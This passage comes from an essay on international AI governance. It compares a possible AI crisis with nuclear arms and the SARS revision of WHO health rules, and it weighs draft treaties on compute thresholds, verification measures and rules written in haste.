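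Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison in this respect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. For a few years after the first atomic bombs, governments seriously discussed handing the technology to an international body, and American officials had drawn up detailed plans. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, and one of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. So even a frightening shock and a finished draft may not be enough to produce an agreement. A limit on AI that froze the American lead could fail for the same reason, and the United States would have little reason to accept one that gave its lead away.

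Blame may also be harder to establish. Investigators traced much of the spread of SARS to one floor of a hotel in Hong Kong. An AI agent might come from a developer in one country, run in a data centre in another, and follow instructions from a customer in a third. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. But developers keep detailed records of what their models do, so an investigator with access to those records might establish the cause of an AI accident more precisely than doctors can trace an infection. Without that access, governments could spend months arguing about whether it was an accident, a crime or an act of war.

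In 2003 WHO's members were revising rules that already bound them, whereas no AI regulations are waiting for revision. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI, which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Such contact could help them exchange facts after an accident. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their leaders' summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

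In some ways, then, governments are closer on AI to where WHO's members stood in 1995 than in 2003. A shock might lead them to ask for rules and then spend years drafting them. AI rules may also face more opposition. Before SARS, most governments paid the health regulations little attention, whereas the US government has openly rejected global governance of AI. A shock can draw attention to neglected rules, but it would also have to change minds to overcome opposition.

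### Preparing a text in advance

Several groups want to shorten the drafting by writing the rules before a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, which would allow development to continue unless auditors found an unacceptable risk. It would work in four steps:

1. Safety institutes set a threshold for the computing power that developers use to train a model, and revise it over time.
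2. Developers above the threshold undergo audits of their models, security and management.
3. If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments make sure that its developer pauses work on it.
4. Governments check compliance by tracking AI chips, requiring reports from cloud companies and inspecting data centres.

The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. It should be easier to accept before a disaster because it is conditional, so governments would not have to agree in advance that AI development must stop. But that disagreement could return at the third step, when an institute in one country tells a company in another to pause.

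Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written a full draft of a stricter agreement. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict some research and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites. The United States and China would lead the council in charge. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless development stops in time, and governments that do not share this fear are unlikely to accept such a strict agreement. Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will does not exist yet, but want measures ready for when world leaders decide to act. They also describe a version that countries could introduce in stages.

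Both proposals need ways to verify compliance. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at short notice if governments have the political will. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. But most of the more advanced methods, including tamper-resistant devices that would check what a chip is doing without revealing a company's secrets, need years of development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore want governments to build the means to stop dangerous development, an "Off Switch", before they decide whether to use it. This work resembles what WHO did with its outbreak network before 2003. It may be more useful than another draft, since a government can support it without accepting any particular limit.

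A draft can also become outdated. WHO's 1998 text relied on reporting syndromes, an approach that failed in trials. An AI treaty based on computing-power thresholds could have a similar problem, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. A treaty that needed every member's approval for each revision would struggle to keep up, which is a good reason to let a technical body set the thresholds.

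### The danger of rules written in a crisis

Governments in a hurry may write bad rules. After an outage, they might regulate the kind of system that failed and overlook a more dangerous one. They would also depend on large developers for technical advice, and those developers could recommend requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who already fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect established companies.

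Bad rules may be difficult to remove. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies when the whole treaty should lapse. Most only explain how a single state can leave. Removing bad rules matters more for AI than it did for the health regulations, because an unnecessary limit on AI could delay medical treatments and economic growth for years, while an unnecessary report takes a health ministry only a little time.

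The response to SARS suggests one way to reduce the danger. At the height of the outbreak, the Assembly called for the revision to be finished but left the details to later negotiations. Governments could respond to an AI shock in the same way, by adopting a few temporary measures and setting a deadline for negotiating permanent ones.

Finke recommends something similar for limits on AI development. The first limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. But companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the whole period preparing to race as soon as it ended.
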